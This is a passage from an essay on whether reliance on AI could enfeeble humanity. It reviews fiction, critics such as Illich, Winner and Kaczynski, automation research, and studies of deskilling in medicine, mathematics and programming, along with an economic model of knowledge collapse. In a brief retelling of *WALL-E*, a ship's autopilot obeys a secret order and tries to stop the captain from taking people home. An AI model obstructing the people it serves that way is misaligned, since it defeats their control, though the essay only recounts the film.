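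In Williamson's story, the harm therefore comes from unlimited protection. A humanoid would tie a child's shoelaces for life in case the child tripped, whereas Russell's well-designed machine would eventually refuse. The story mostly illustrates the problem of machines that pursue a badly chosen goal, since the humanoids do not do what people ask. The free trial is the part that fits the enfeeblement argument, because people invite the humanoids in.

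The Pixar film *WALL-E* (2008) is gentler. Its humans have spent seven centuries on a starship, floating in chairs with screens in front of their faces and meals in cups. They are very fat and can hardly stand, which the film attributes partly to low gravity. Here the machines work, and ease has shaped both the passengers' bodies and what they pay attention to. Then the captain becomes curious about Earth, asks the ship's computer one question after another, and decides to take everybody home. The autopilot, following an old secret order from people who had given up on the planet, tries to stop him, but he struggles to his feet and switches it off.

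In *WALL-E*, the wish to act survives seven hundred years of disuse, and knowledge stored in a machine revives it. This outcome is fictional, as is the opposite one in Forster's story.

### What a story can establish

A story can show that a sequence of events is coherent. Forster's describes, step by step, how ordinary, fairly intelligent people let the system that keeps them alive decay. Anyone who thinks this could never happen has to say which step is impossible, and a reader might well be unable to name one.

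A story cannot show that the path it describes is likely, because its author chooses every step. Extra detail can even mislead readers. It makes the story easier to picture but less probable, since all the details have to come true together.

In each of these stories, it takes more than comfort to make people helpless. Forster's officials kill babies who show signs of growing up strong, and they refuse Kuno's request to become a father. Wells relies on hundreds of thousands of years of natural selection, Williamson on brain surgery, and *WALL-E* on a secret order. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* conditions its citizens before they are born. This may only be because a plot needs villains. But it could also be that when these writers tried to imagine a whole population drifting into helplessness, they kept thinking of people who would escape it.

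### Sleepwalking, thresholds and the off switch

Several theorists have made the case in nonfiction. "Technologies as Forms of Life", an essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner, describes "technological somnambulism", or sleepwalking. People think of a technology as a tool that they can pick up and put down. Its makers and its users are usually different people, so few users think about the choices that went into it. Meanwhile, everyday life changes to fit the technology. Winner imagines one man walking down a street and another driving along it. The walker can stop to look in a window or talk to a neighbour. The driver can barely exchange a greeting with him before the car has gone past, though neither man chose to make conversation harder.

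Winner's sleepwalkers still have all their abilities but have failed to notice what they were choosing. This is a more hopeful diagnosis than Forster's, because sleepwalkers can wake up. But noticing might not be enough if what they chose has already become hard to change.

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argues that tools, among which he counts schools and hospitals, can pass two thresholds. They clearly help people after the first, but after the second they begin to defeat their own purpose and disable the people they serve. Illich often used cars as an example. He estimated that a typical American man spent 1,600 hours a year on his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles. That is less than five miles an hour, not much faster than walking.

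By then the man cannot simply go back to walking, because planners have built the city for cars and his job is twenty miles away. Illich called this a "radical monopoly". It shows that people can become dependent on a technology without losing any skill, since the man can still walk. Similarly, a translator who refuses to use AI might keep all her skills and still find that no client will wait for her.

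The second threshold in Illich's theory is difficult to locate. He thought that by the mid-1950s medicine had reached it and doctors were creating new illnesses and new kinds of dependence. But life expectancy in rich countries has risen by several years since then, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that medicine had already begun to defeat its purpose.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Most of it concerns genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, but early on he quotes a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He learned only on turning the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, who had killed three people with home-made bombs. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions murderous but felt that the reasoning in the passage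 needed an answer.

In the passage, people accept more and more of the machines' decisions because those decisions bring better results than their own. Power shifts to the machines without anyone deliberately handing it over or the machines seizing it. In time, running society requires decisions so complex that no human can make them intelligently, and the machines are then in effective control. People cannot switch the machines off because they depend on them so heavily that doing so would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also considers a future in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and everyone else lives like contented domestic animals.

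The line about suicide proves less than it seems to. Switching off the electricity grid for good would already kill a great many people, but people still control the grid because engineers understand it and can replace it piece by piece. The earlier step, where no human can judge the machines' decisions well enough to correct them, matters more. If people can still repair a machine while it runs, being unable to switch it off safely is much less worrying.

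In a reply to Joy, John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused him of tunnel vision because his forecast left out the social forces that shape how people use technology. The same criticism applies to Kaczynski's passage. Decades might pass between the first good decision by a machine and the last decision that a person could have made, and those decades would include lawsuits, strikes, elections and scandals. Some of these would presumably slow the drift toward dependence, but they would not necessarily stop it, since each transfer of a decision would still look like an improvement at the time.

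### The record of past warnings

People have warned about dependence on technology for more than two thousand years, and civilisation has survived, but the old warnings were not entirely wrong.

Thamus's objection to writing, which we know only from Plato's written account, was partly right about memory. Albert Lord, an American scholar who studied oral poets in Yugoslavia, found that they could compose very long songs as they performed. He concluded that a singer who came to think of a song as a fixed text lost that ability. Most literate people have never had it. But writing lets a reader check a claim against its source, follow a proof too long to hold in the head, and learn from someone who died centuries ago.

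Calculators had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Few people can now use a slide rule or find a square root by hand, and few regret losing these skills. Parents and teachers worried more about ordinary arithmetic. In 1986, Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart pooled 79 studies of schoolchildren and found that pupils who used calculators alongside normal teaching generally kept their pen-and-paper skills, and that average pupils improved. The exception was fourth grade (age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. This fits Plato's distinction fairly well, since children of that age are still learning the skills that the calculator replaces.

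Printed maps probably left travellers with somewhat less local knowledge. Someone with a map has less reason to memorise landmarks or ask the way, but she can go where nobody she knows has been. She still has to work out where she is, choose a route, and notice when the road does not match the map.

All three cases give some support to the critics' premise that people lose abilities they do not use, but the critics were wrong if they expected general helplessness. People mostly spent the effort they saved on something harder, which counts against the idea that losing particular skills leads to a loss of agency.

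How reassuring this is depends on how similar AI is to earlier tools such as the pen. Suppose, very crudely, that humanity has adopted ten tools as important as writing and none has ruined it. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such cases, then gives a chance of (0 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 8 per cent, that the next one will be disastrous. That would be an uncomfortably high chance of losing the human future, and the estimate applies only if the next tool is of the same kind as the others.

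There are good reasons to doubt that assumption. Someone with a pen must still decide what to write, and someone with a map must still decide where to go. The enfeeblement argument is about a machine that could also take over the harder task people would have moved on to. Critics of earlier tools could also have claimed that their case was different, and Thamus more or less did, since he thought writing would replace understanding as well as memory. The false alarms are therefore a good reason to distrust anyone who predicts the ruin of civilisation just because a skill has been lost. But they are much weaker evidence about a machine that makes decisions, because people using pens, calculators and maps still made the decisions themselves.

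A closer precedent for that may be a servant or a minister. The last Merovingian kings of the Franks supposedly left government to their chief officials, the mayors of the palace, until one of them, Pippin, took the crown in 751. But this account comes largely from writers who served Pippin's dynasty and had reason to exaggerate. The comparison is also imperfect because Pippin wanted to be king, while the safe machines in this argument would not seek power.

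## Dependence and the loss of skill

Everyone already depends on strangers. A woman in a city eats bread from wheat she could not grow and heats her flat with electricity she could not generate. She might die if both supplies stopped for a month, but few people would call her enfeebled. Depending on others also lets people specialize, since nobody would have time to become a surgeon if everyone had to grow their own wheat. So it isn't obvious why depending on AI as well should be worse.

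An ordinary division of labour preserves skills that most people lack. Most people cannot farm, but farmers practise every day and teach others, so when one retires, another can take over. City dwellers depend on farmers, but their society can replace any one of them. If machines did all the farming and no one remembered how, the whole society would depend on something that none of its members could replace or repair.

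Something like this has happened on a small scale. In the 2000s, the United States needed a secret material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish its W76 nuclear warheads, but it had stopped making the material years earlier. The factory had kept few records, and most of the people who had made Fogbank had retired or left. Engineers needed several years and tens of millions of dollars to make it again. So a lost skill can sometimes be recovered. But those engineers still had related skills, including chemistry, and a society that had lost those too would have found the job much harder.

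A production process can work without anyone understanding all of it. In his 1958 essay "I, Pencil", Leonard Read argued that no single person knows how to make a pencil, because that would mean knowing how to mine graphite, fell cedars and mix lacquer. Pencils still reach the shops because somebody knows how to do each step. A few people can therefore be enough to keep a skill, as long as they can really do it. Engineers who have spent ten years watching a machine run a power grid may not be able to run it themselves.

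### Tools as part of the mind

Some philosophers would deny that a person who relies on a machine has lost an ability. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks the address up in a notebook where he writes everything down. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. They attach four conditions: he always has the notebook with him, he can consult it easily, he trusts it without checking, and he accepted its contents in the past.

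On this view, a programmer who writes good code with an AI system is good at writing code. Most experiments on AI and skill take the AI away before testing people, which would be like testing Otto without his notebook.

This objection is reasonable when the aid is as dependable as Otto's notebook, but a chatbot meets the conditions less well. Otto wrote the entries himself, while a chatbot produces answers that its user has never seen before and may be unable to judge. Pillay (2026) points out in TIME that people can now hand over analysis, ideas and decisions as well as memory. If the instruction to go to the museum had originated in the notebook, it would be odd to call the decision Otto's own just because he carried the notebook.

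Accepting the extended mind thesis also makes dependence more worrying in one respect. If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, stealing it is more like injuring him than robbing him. By the same reasoning, a company that raised its prices or shut down its AI service would disable part of its customers' minds.

### One handover at a time

People rarely decide to give up a skill. Suppose an accountant needs 60 minutes to prepare a client's accounts by hand and 20 with AI, a saving of 40 minutes. After two years she is out of practice and would need 80 minutes by hand. The AI now saves her an hour, even if it has not improved. Going back to working by hand gets harder every year, although using the AI was the sensible choice each time. If she had refused to use it from the start, she would have faced the competitive pressure that Hendrycks and Mazeika describe.

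AI assistance can make people much more productive. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) review one study in which call-centre workers resolved 15 per cent more problems with an AI assistant, and another in which programmers finished a task 55.5 per cent faster. The least experienced workers usually gained the most. They also have the most left to learn, so the people with the strongest reason to delegate are often those whom delegating harms most later.

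Shen and Tamkin's work gives some idea of how readily people delegate to AI. In their first pilot, with 39 programmers, 35 per cent of those who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot, with 107 people, about a quarter still did despite explicit warnings. These were online workers who wanted to finish quickly, so the figures may overstate how hard other people would find it to abstain. In the main study, 16 of the 25 AI users whose screens the researchers could watch had the AI write code for them. Within 35 minutes, four people went from asking a question or two to letting it write everything.

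### Taking over when out of practice

In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why partly automated systems can be hard on the people who run them. Designers automate a plant because they think human operators are unreliable. But they cannot automate everything, so they leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something goes wrong.

The operator needs practice to stay skilled enough to take over, but the machine has removed that practice. She also needs to be more skilled than when she ran the plant every day, because she has to step in when conditions are unusual. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Even an attentive operator has no good way to check the machine's decisions as it makes them, because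 it weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster.

Bainbridge noticed that this problem could go unseen in the first automated plants because their operators had once run the process by hand and still remembered how. The next generation would not have that experience. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand for a short time each shift or practice on a simulator.

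In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft could still fly, but the pilots had little training in flying by hand at high altitude. They stalled it and did not recover, and all 228 people on board died less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected. Still, automation has almost certainly made flying much safer overall, so the crash is a reason to train pilots better rather than to get rid of autopilots.

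Very capable AI might fix most of its own breakdowns. But somebody would still have to judge whether it was doing what people wanted, and that person would have even less daily practice than Bainbridge's operators.

Psychologists use the term automation complacency for poor monitoring of a system that one trusts. It differs from hedonistic complacency, in which a person may know that an alarm is real but not feel like responding. A night guard who has heard two hundred false alarms may ignore the next one, even though he is uncomfortable and keen to catch burglars, because he misjudges how much to trust the alarm.

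Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave study "cognitive surrender", their term for people adopting a chatbot's judgement as their own, which is closely related to automation complacency. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Dolan (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid through cognitive offloading?*, reports that people solving puzzles often submitted wrong answers because the chatbot had confidently suggested them, and that many still did so when the researchers paid for correct ones. People who were good at unfamiliar problems, or who enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to do this. Since many people made these errors even when paid to be right, a lack of motivation is probably not the whole explanation.

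Poor monitoring has practical remedies. Airports, for example, insert fake images of weapons into luggage X-rays so that screeners regularly find something. It is much harder to think of a remedy for people who no longer care about what they are monitoring.

### Losing a skill one already has

People can lose a skill through lack of practice, called skill decay, or fail to learn it at all. The best-known evidence that AI causes skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun to use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months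 after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648).

If the loss of skill caused the whole drop, about one patient in seventeen had an adenoma that the doctors missed but would have found a few months earlier. But *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives a confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and lists other possible causes, such as the season or a change in the kind of patient. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, mention that the later patients were randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. This makes the later patients comparable with one another, but not with the earlier ones.

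A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no significant loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

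Pedersen and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile the two results. The Polish doctors whom Budzyń and colleagues tested were still using AI on other patients in the same weeks, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. AI might lead doctors to search the screen less actively, since another study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that their eyes travel less when the system is on. If so, the Polish doctors may have picked up a bad habit that would wear off, rather than lost an ability.

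The Norwegian result also offers only limited reassurance. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some may have been averse to using it. Any who never relied on the system had no reason to lose skill because of it. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but they were also gaining experience throughout the study, which could have hidden some decay, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Even for the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a drop of about five percentage points. The evidence that AI causes lasting skill decay is still weak, but an effect as large as the one reported from Poland would matter a great deal to patients.

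### Failing to learn

The evidence is stronger for people who have not yet learned the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Each session began with an ordinary mathematics lesson. Then the students practised, some with only their books and notes, some with a standard chatbot that used GPT-4, and some with a version designed to act as a tutor. Finally, everyone took an exam without help on the same kind of problem.

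During practice, students with the standard chatbot scored 48 per cent higher than those with books, and students with the tutor scored 127 per cent higher. In the exam, the chatbot group scored 17 per cent lower than the book group, while the tutor group did about as well as the book group.

According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the harm arose because most students asked the standard chatbot for the answer, which was right only 51 per cent of the time, and copied it. They also believed they had learned as much as everyone else, which is the false wisdom Thamus expected writing to produce.

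Part of the harm may have come from the wrong answers, and newer models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics. That might help students who read the solutions carefully, but it would do little for students who copy them, who would have even less reason to check.

Shen and Tamkin found a similar effect in adults who program for a living. They recruited 52 people who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code that helps a program do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use an AI assistant that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the other group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes typing questions to the assistant.

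The largest gap was in debugging, or finding out why code does not work. The people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, so they got more practice. Debugging is also the skill people need to check code written by an AI, so the loss affected the ability that Bainbridge's operator would need in an emergency.

Averages hide a great deal here, because people used the assistant in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six groups.

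| What people did with the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code and pasted that in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
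| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people in the last row let the AI write their code, as those in the first row did, and spent less than five extra minutes asking questions. But there were only two of them, and they chose their own method, so perhaps people who like to understand things both ask more questions and do better in quizzes.

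According to InfoQ (2026), the commentator Tom Smykowski objected that the study measures how people learn a new library, not how AI affects programmers in general. The researchers also gave the quiz right after the task, so they could not tell what participants would remember a month later.

Other research suggests that such losses can last for weeks. Dolan describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who had researched a topic with a chatbot remembered much less of it 45 days later than students who had studied it in the traditional way. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool that helps people reflect on their use of AI, cites an analysis of 3.2 million exercises that students did with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the problems it could solve and did worse on those topics in later supervised tests. The analysis is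 observational, and other things changed for students in those years, but it covers ordinary study outside the laboratory.

Failing to learn a skill is probably worse than letting one decay. People usually relearn skills faster than they learned them, so a doctor who has become careless might need only a few weeks of practice. A student who never understood algebra has to start from the beginning, and she cannot teach it to anyone else.

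### The essay experiment and its critics

The most famous study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is also one of the hardest to interpret. Over three sessions, 54 people wrote essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 used no tools. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how far the signals from different parts of the brain are linked. Its members also felt less ownership of their essays and struggled to quote them a few minutes later. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session. Those who had used ChatGPT now wrote without it, and they still showed weaker connectivity in some frequency bands.

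Most of these results are unsurprising. People's brains do less when a machine does part of the work, and people tend not to remember sentences they did not write. Only the fourth session offers evidence on whether the effect lasts once the tool is gone, and it had few participants.

Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that Kosmyna and colleagues' study would have needed about 159 participants for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Researchers commonly aim for only 80 per cent, but 54 people is a small sample in any case. They also find that Kosmyna and colleagues did not explain clearly how they corrected for up to a thousand statistical comparisons, and that the preprint contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the last session. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seems to have had more strong brain connections than the group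 without tools. People in the fourth session wrote on topics they had already written about, so familiarity could explain part of the difference.

Kosmyna herself told Scientific American that the study did not find stupidity and could not show whether regular chatbot use changes how people think in the long run. The study adds little to the case for premise 2, for which the experiments with students and programmers are much stronger evidence.

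### Skills and basic abilities

In a short paper, the psychologists Cash and colleagues distinguish skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn skills, such as arithmetic or flying an aircraft, through practice. Basic abilities, such as attention and working memory (how much a person can keep in mind at once), support all of those skills. Cash and colleagues argue that handing practice over to AI will almost certainly harm skills, but that basic abilities are probably harder to damage.

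Their reason is that basic abilities are hard to improve. People who spend weeks on memory exercises get better at those exercises but hardly better at anything else. If weeks of practice barely improve working memory, a lack of practice presumably does it little harm.

This is a good argument for adults, but it does not quite follow, because a trait can be hard to raise and still easy to lower. Hunger can stunt a child's growth, even though extra food will not make a well-fed child much taller. Cash and colleagues mention a possible example, since schooling seems to raise basic abilities modestly. Children who went through school with AI doing most of their work might miss some of that gain. Nobody has yet followed such children for long enough to know, and Cash and colleagues treat it as an open question.

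The enfeeblement argument can rest on the loss of skills alone, since that would be enough to make people dependent. A person with an excellent working memory still cannot repair a power station if she has never learned how one works. But people with intact basic abilities could relearn what earlier generations knew much more easily.

### Preventing the loss

The tutor in the Turkish experiment used the same underlying model as the chatbot that harmed learning. Teachers had written instructions that made it give hints instead of answers, and had supplied it with the correct solutions. These changes prevented nearly all of the harm, so access to AI does not by itself damage learning. Because Bastani and colleagues made both changes at once, their experiment cannot show how much of the benefit came from the hints and how much from the correct solutions.

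The tutor did not improve learning either. Its users scored more than twice as high as the book group in practice but did no better in the exam, although they thought they had. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that their instructions to the model were fairly simple, and a better tutor might well do more. Research in medicine also hints that AI can help people learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in examinations they later performed, though the study included only six doctors.

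The harder problem is getting people to choose the tutor. The students with the standard chatbot did not notice that they were learning less, so they would have had no reason to switch. In the experiment, the researchers assigned the programs, and an exam at the end counted towards the students' grades. A school can arrange both. An employer who pays for finished work has less reason to, and an adult alone at home can always open the other program. Brief use of AI may also make people give up sooner on hard problems, as researchers found in an experiment with more than 1,200 people, described by Built In. If so, some pupils would give up on a tutor that requires effort.

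Keeping up a skill can also harm other people. In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5 per cent of patients with AI and in 31.9 per cent without it. If a hospital made such doctors work without AI to keep in practice, about eight in every hundred patients they examined might go home with a polyp that AI would have helped to find. Simulators and recorded cases avoid this, and so does having the doctor examine an image first and the AI check it afterwards. But the checking takes extra time, and a hospital that is short of doctors will be tempted to skip the doctor's unaided examination.

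## Shared knowledge and the next generation

A surgeon who is out of practice can regain her skill, or at least tell a student what to watch for. But if surgeons retire without teaching anyone, the skill can vanish even though nobody who had it got worse at it. Small losses also add up over generations. If each one passes on 90 per cent of what it knows and adds nothing, 59 per cent is left after five.

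Russell's trillion person-years of learning and teaching show roughly how much work it has taken to avoid this. About 130 million children are born each year, and at his average of ten years each, educating them takes more than a billion person-years.

Russell fears that societies will stop rewarding learning once machines remove the need for it, and he told 80,000 Hours that even scientific curiosity is a product of culture. Latin is a fair test of whether the rewards outlast the need. European scholars had mostly stopped writing in it by the end of the eighteenth century, and fewer people studied it after that, as Russell would expect. But schools went on rewarding it for well over a century, and Oxford and Cambridge required it of applicants until about 1960. Millions of people also study chess, although it was never much use and machines play it far better than they do.

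### Knowledge that nobody is paid to produce

Suppose an engineer spends an afternoon tracking down a rare bug and gets a working system. If she also explains the fix on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, the explanation mostly helps strangers. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) gives this example in presenting a model of what happens when AI makes this kind of problem-solving unnecessary.

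In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and knowledge of one's own case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. Effort to learn produces both. People make the effort for the sake of their own case, since each person's addition to general knowledge is tiny and nobody pays for it. When an AI system offers accurate advice about the individual case, people have less reason to study, so they study less and produce less general knowledge.

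The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of the community's best estimate of something that affects everyone and keeps changing, such as which drugs work against the infections now going round. Precision is one divided by the variance of the error, so a higher X means smaller errors. From one period to the next, X follows this rule:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + gE(t)) + s²

Here E is people's total effort, g is how much general knowledge a unit of effort yields, and s² is how fast knowledge goes out of date. Learning adds gE to the stock. Then the world changes, which adds s² to the variance, so X cannot exceed 1/s² however hard people study.

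Suppose s² = 0.1 and effort stays fixed. With gE = 2, the stock settles near 3.58, where new learning exactly makes up for what goes out of date. With gE = 1, it settles near 2.70. If everyone stops learning, it falls from 3.58 to about 0.78 in ten periods. In the model, a general judgement is correct if it is within one unit of the truth, which has probability 2Φ(√X) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chances of a correct judgement at these three stocks are about 0.94, 0.90 and 0.62, respectively.

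Halving the effort does little damage here, although the share of wrong judgements rises from about 6 to 10 per cent. If people resumed their old effort after the ten idle periods, the stock would return to about 3.3 within three more periods.

### How the stock can fall to zero

In the full model, people choose how much effort to make, and they make less as general knowledge declines. A doctor who doesn't understand a disease gains little by examining the patient more carefully. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that knowledge of one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge, so the reward for effort is proportional to the chance of a correct general judgement. The drop in effort then reduces general knowledge further.

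This spiral doesn't have to end in collapse, because a smaller stock also loses less. When X is small, the stock loses about s²X² per period, so halving it cuts the loss to a quarter. Halving it also cuts the reward for effort by about 29 per cent, because the chance of a correct judgement is then roughly proportional to √X. Whether the stock collapses depends on how strongly people respond to the smaller reward. Economists measure this by the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 4, effort also falls to a quarter (0.71⁴ ≈ 0.25), the same proportion as the loss. If it is higher, effort falls by more than the loss, and a small stock keeps shrinking.

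A simplified version of the model shows how much this feedback matters. It uses an elasticity of 5, keeps s² = 0.1 and starts from gE = 2. AI then reduces the effort people would make at any given level of general knowledge.

| Effort at a given stock, compared with before AI | Long-run stock if effort stays there | Long-run stock if effort also falls with the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.58 | 3.58 |
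| 50% | 2.70 | 2.27 |
| 20% | 1.81 | 0 |

The zero in the last row represents knowledge collapse, a lasting state in which shared general knowledge has vanished. In the full model, collapse requires an elasticity above 4 and either very accurate AI advice or a stock of shared knowledge that is already too low. While the advice is below a certain accuracy, a society can settle at a high level of knowledge or at zero, depending on where it starts, but above that accuracy it always ends at zero. A slight improvement in the advice can therefore eliminate the high level, though the decline would take many periods.

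If the elasticity is below 4, better advice still reduces general knowledge but does not eliminate it. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives the example of professions with mandatory training, where people cannot easily cut back on learning.

An elasticity above 4 is high. If the reward for learning fell by 10 per cent, people would do at least a third less of it. Studies of individual workers usually find that their hours respond to pay with an elasticity below 1. Learning may be more sensitive, since people can often skip it and still pay the rent, but the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues is purely theoretical and does not estimate the elasticity.

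There is evidence that activity on Stack Overflow has fallen as programmers turned to AI, and that people read and edit Wikipedia less on topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This fits the claim that people contribute less to shared knowledge when AI gives them a more convenient option. It doesn't show how much knowledge was lost, since some of the questions people stopped posting would have had familiar answers.

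### Less accurate advice, or better sharing

More accurate AI advice helps the person who receives it but reduces the general knowledge left to later generations. Acemoglu and colleagues find that as advice improves, the benefit of further accuracy shrinks because there is less room for improvement. The harm grows because each further loss of general knowledge matters more when little is left. Under a mild technical condition, welfare therefore rises with accuracy up to a point and then falls, even when the elasticity is below 4. For some values, welfare is highest with no AI advice.

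One proposed remedy is to make AI advice less precise by adding random error. If shared knowledge has already fallen too far, a regulator would first ban the advice until knowledge recovered, then allow it permanently at whatever level of accuracy works best. The ban would fail if knowledge had fallen so low that people would not rebuild it even without AI.

This policy looks better in the model than it would in a hospital, where doctors would have to give today's patients worse advice than they could. Welfare in the model is a long-run average that no temporary period can change, so the harm to those patients is left out. By that measure, even a ban lasting three centuries would do no harm. The wrong limit would also be easy to choose. When collapse is possible and the community is very large, the best precision is more than four-fifths of the precision that causes collapse, so a limit set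 25 per cent too high would cause collapse.

Better pooling of what people learn is a more attractive remedy. Public forums, open repositories and professional networks let one person's discovery reach more people, which makes general knowledge richer and further learning more worthwhile. In the model, better pooling always raises welfare, but the returns diminish steeply. In very large communities, the precision of advice that a society can tolerate grows only with the logarithm of the number of people who share knowledge, so doubling that precision would require roughly squaring the number of people.

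The most direct response to unpaid work is to pay for it. Societies already do this through universities, research grants and prizes, and could pay the engineer who writes up her bug. This would also spare patients worse advice.

### Which assumptions matter

Everyone in the model acts for a single period and gains nothing from what the community will know later. Longer lives would not change much by themselves, since one person among millions would still get only a tiny share of the benefit from her own contribution. Some large organisations would benefit more, and might support learning that no individual would pay for. A national health service would treat its future patients better if its doctors kept learning, and an AI company that relied on human knowledge to train its models would have a reason to pay people to produce more.

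People in the model also never study out of curiosity, because the model treats effort only as a burden. If a few enthusiasts kept up a tenth of the original effort (gE = 0.2) whatever the reward, the stock in the simple example would settle near 1.32 and the chance of a correct general judgement would be about 0.75, which is much worse than 0.94 but not a collapse. If Russell is right that culture produces curiosity, however, the number of enthusiasts might fall too.

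A related assumption is that the two kinds of learning are tightly linked. In the basic model, halving someone's effort halves her contribution to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider cases where the contribution falls more slowly. If it falls only with the square root of effort, collapse requires an elasticity above 8.

The assumption most in doubt is that AI adds little general knowledge of its own. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI generates without human effort. The extension adds a constant amount, d, to the stock in each period:

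1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + gE(t) + d) + s²

If d is above zero, the stock can no longer fall to zero. With d = 0.2 in the simple example, the stock settles near 1.32 even if no human learns anything. With d = 2, it stays at 3.58, and machines have fully replaced human learning as a source of general knowledge. The danger of collapse therefore depends on how much AI can discover.

That probably varies by field. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that AI can produce real novelty where a machine can check the answer, as in games, formal proofs and finding faster algorithms. Where checking is slow or expensive, a system that learns from its own output may only repeat its mistakes. So general knowledge might be fairly secure in mathematics and much less secure in teaching or foreign policy, where it can take decades to find out who was right.

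In the extension, discoveries by AI also lead people to make more effort, because more general knowledge makes it more worthwhile to study one's own case. More accurate personal advice still reduces effort, so the overall effect depends on whether AI improves faster at making discoveries or at giving personal advice.

But X can be high while people understand little, if machines produce and apply most of the knowledge. A patient can take the right pill without knowing any pharmacology. This casts doubt on the assumption that personal advice is worthless without general knowledge, since a capable system could supply both. The model also treats knowledge collapse and the loss of human understanding as one worry, but decisions could remain excellent for centuries while the number of people able to check them fell to almost none. The enfeeblement argument depends only on the loss of human understanding,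 so extra knowledge from AI is a weaker reply to it than to the fear of knowledge collapse.

### Lost apprenticeships

Some knowledge, which economists call tacit knowledge, is hard to pool because nobody can write it down. A junior banker who fills in financial models for a senior colleague also sees which numbers make the colleague suspicious and when she ignores the usual method. The philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that this kind of skill could pass "only by example from master to apprentice", and that the apprentice also picks up rules the master does not know she follows.

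In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), the economist Enrique Ide models what happens when machines take over novices' tasks. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts hire several novices each, who do the routine work and become as skilled as the expert they worked for. Output grows over time because the best experts pass their skill to several people each, while the least skilled drop out of production and teach nobody.

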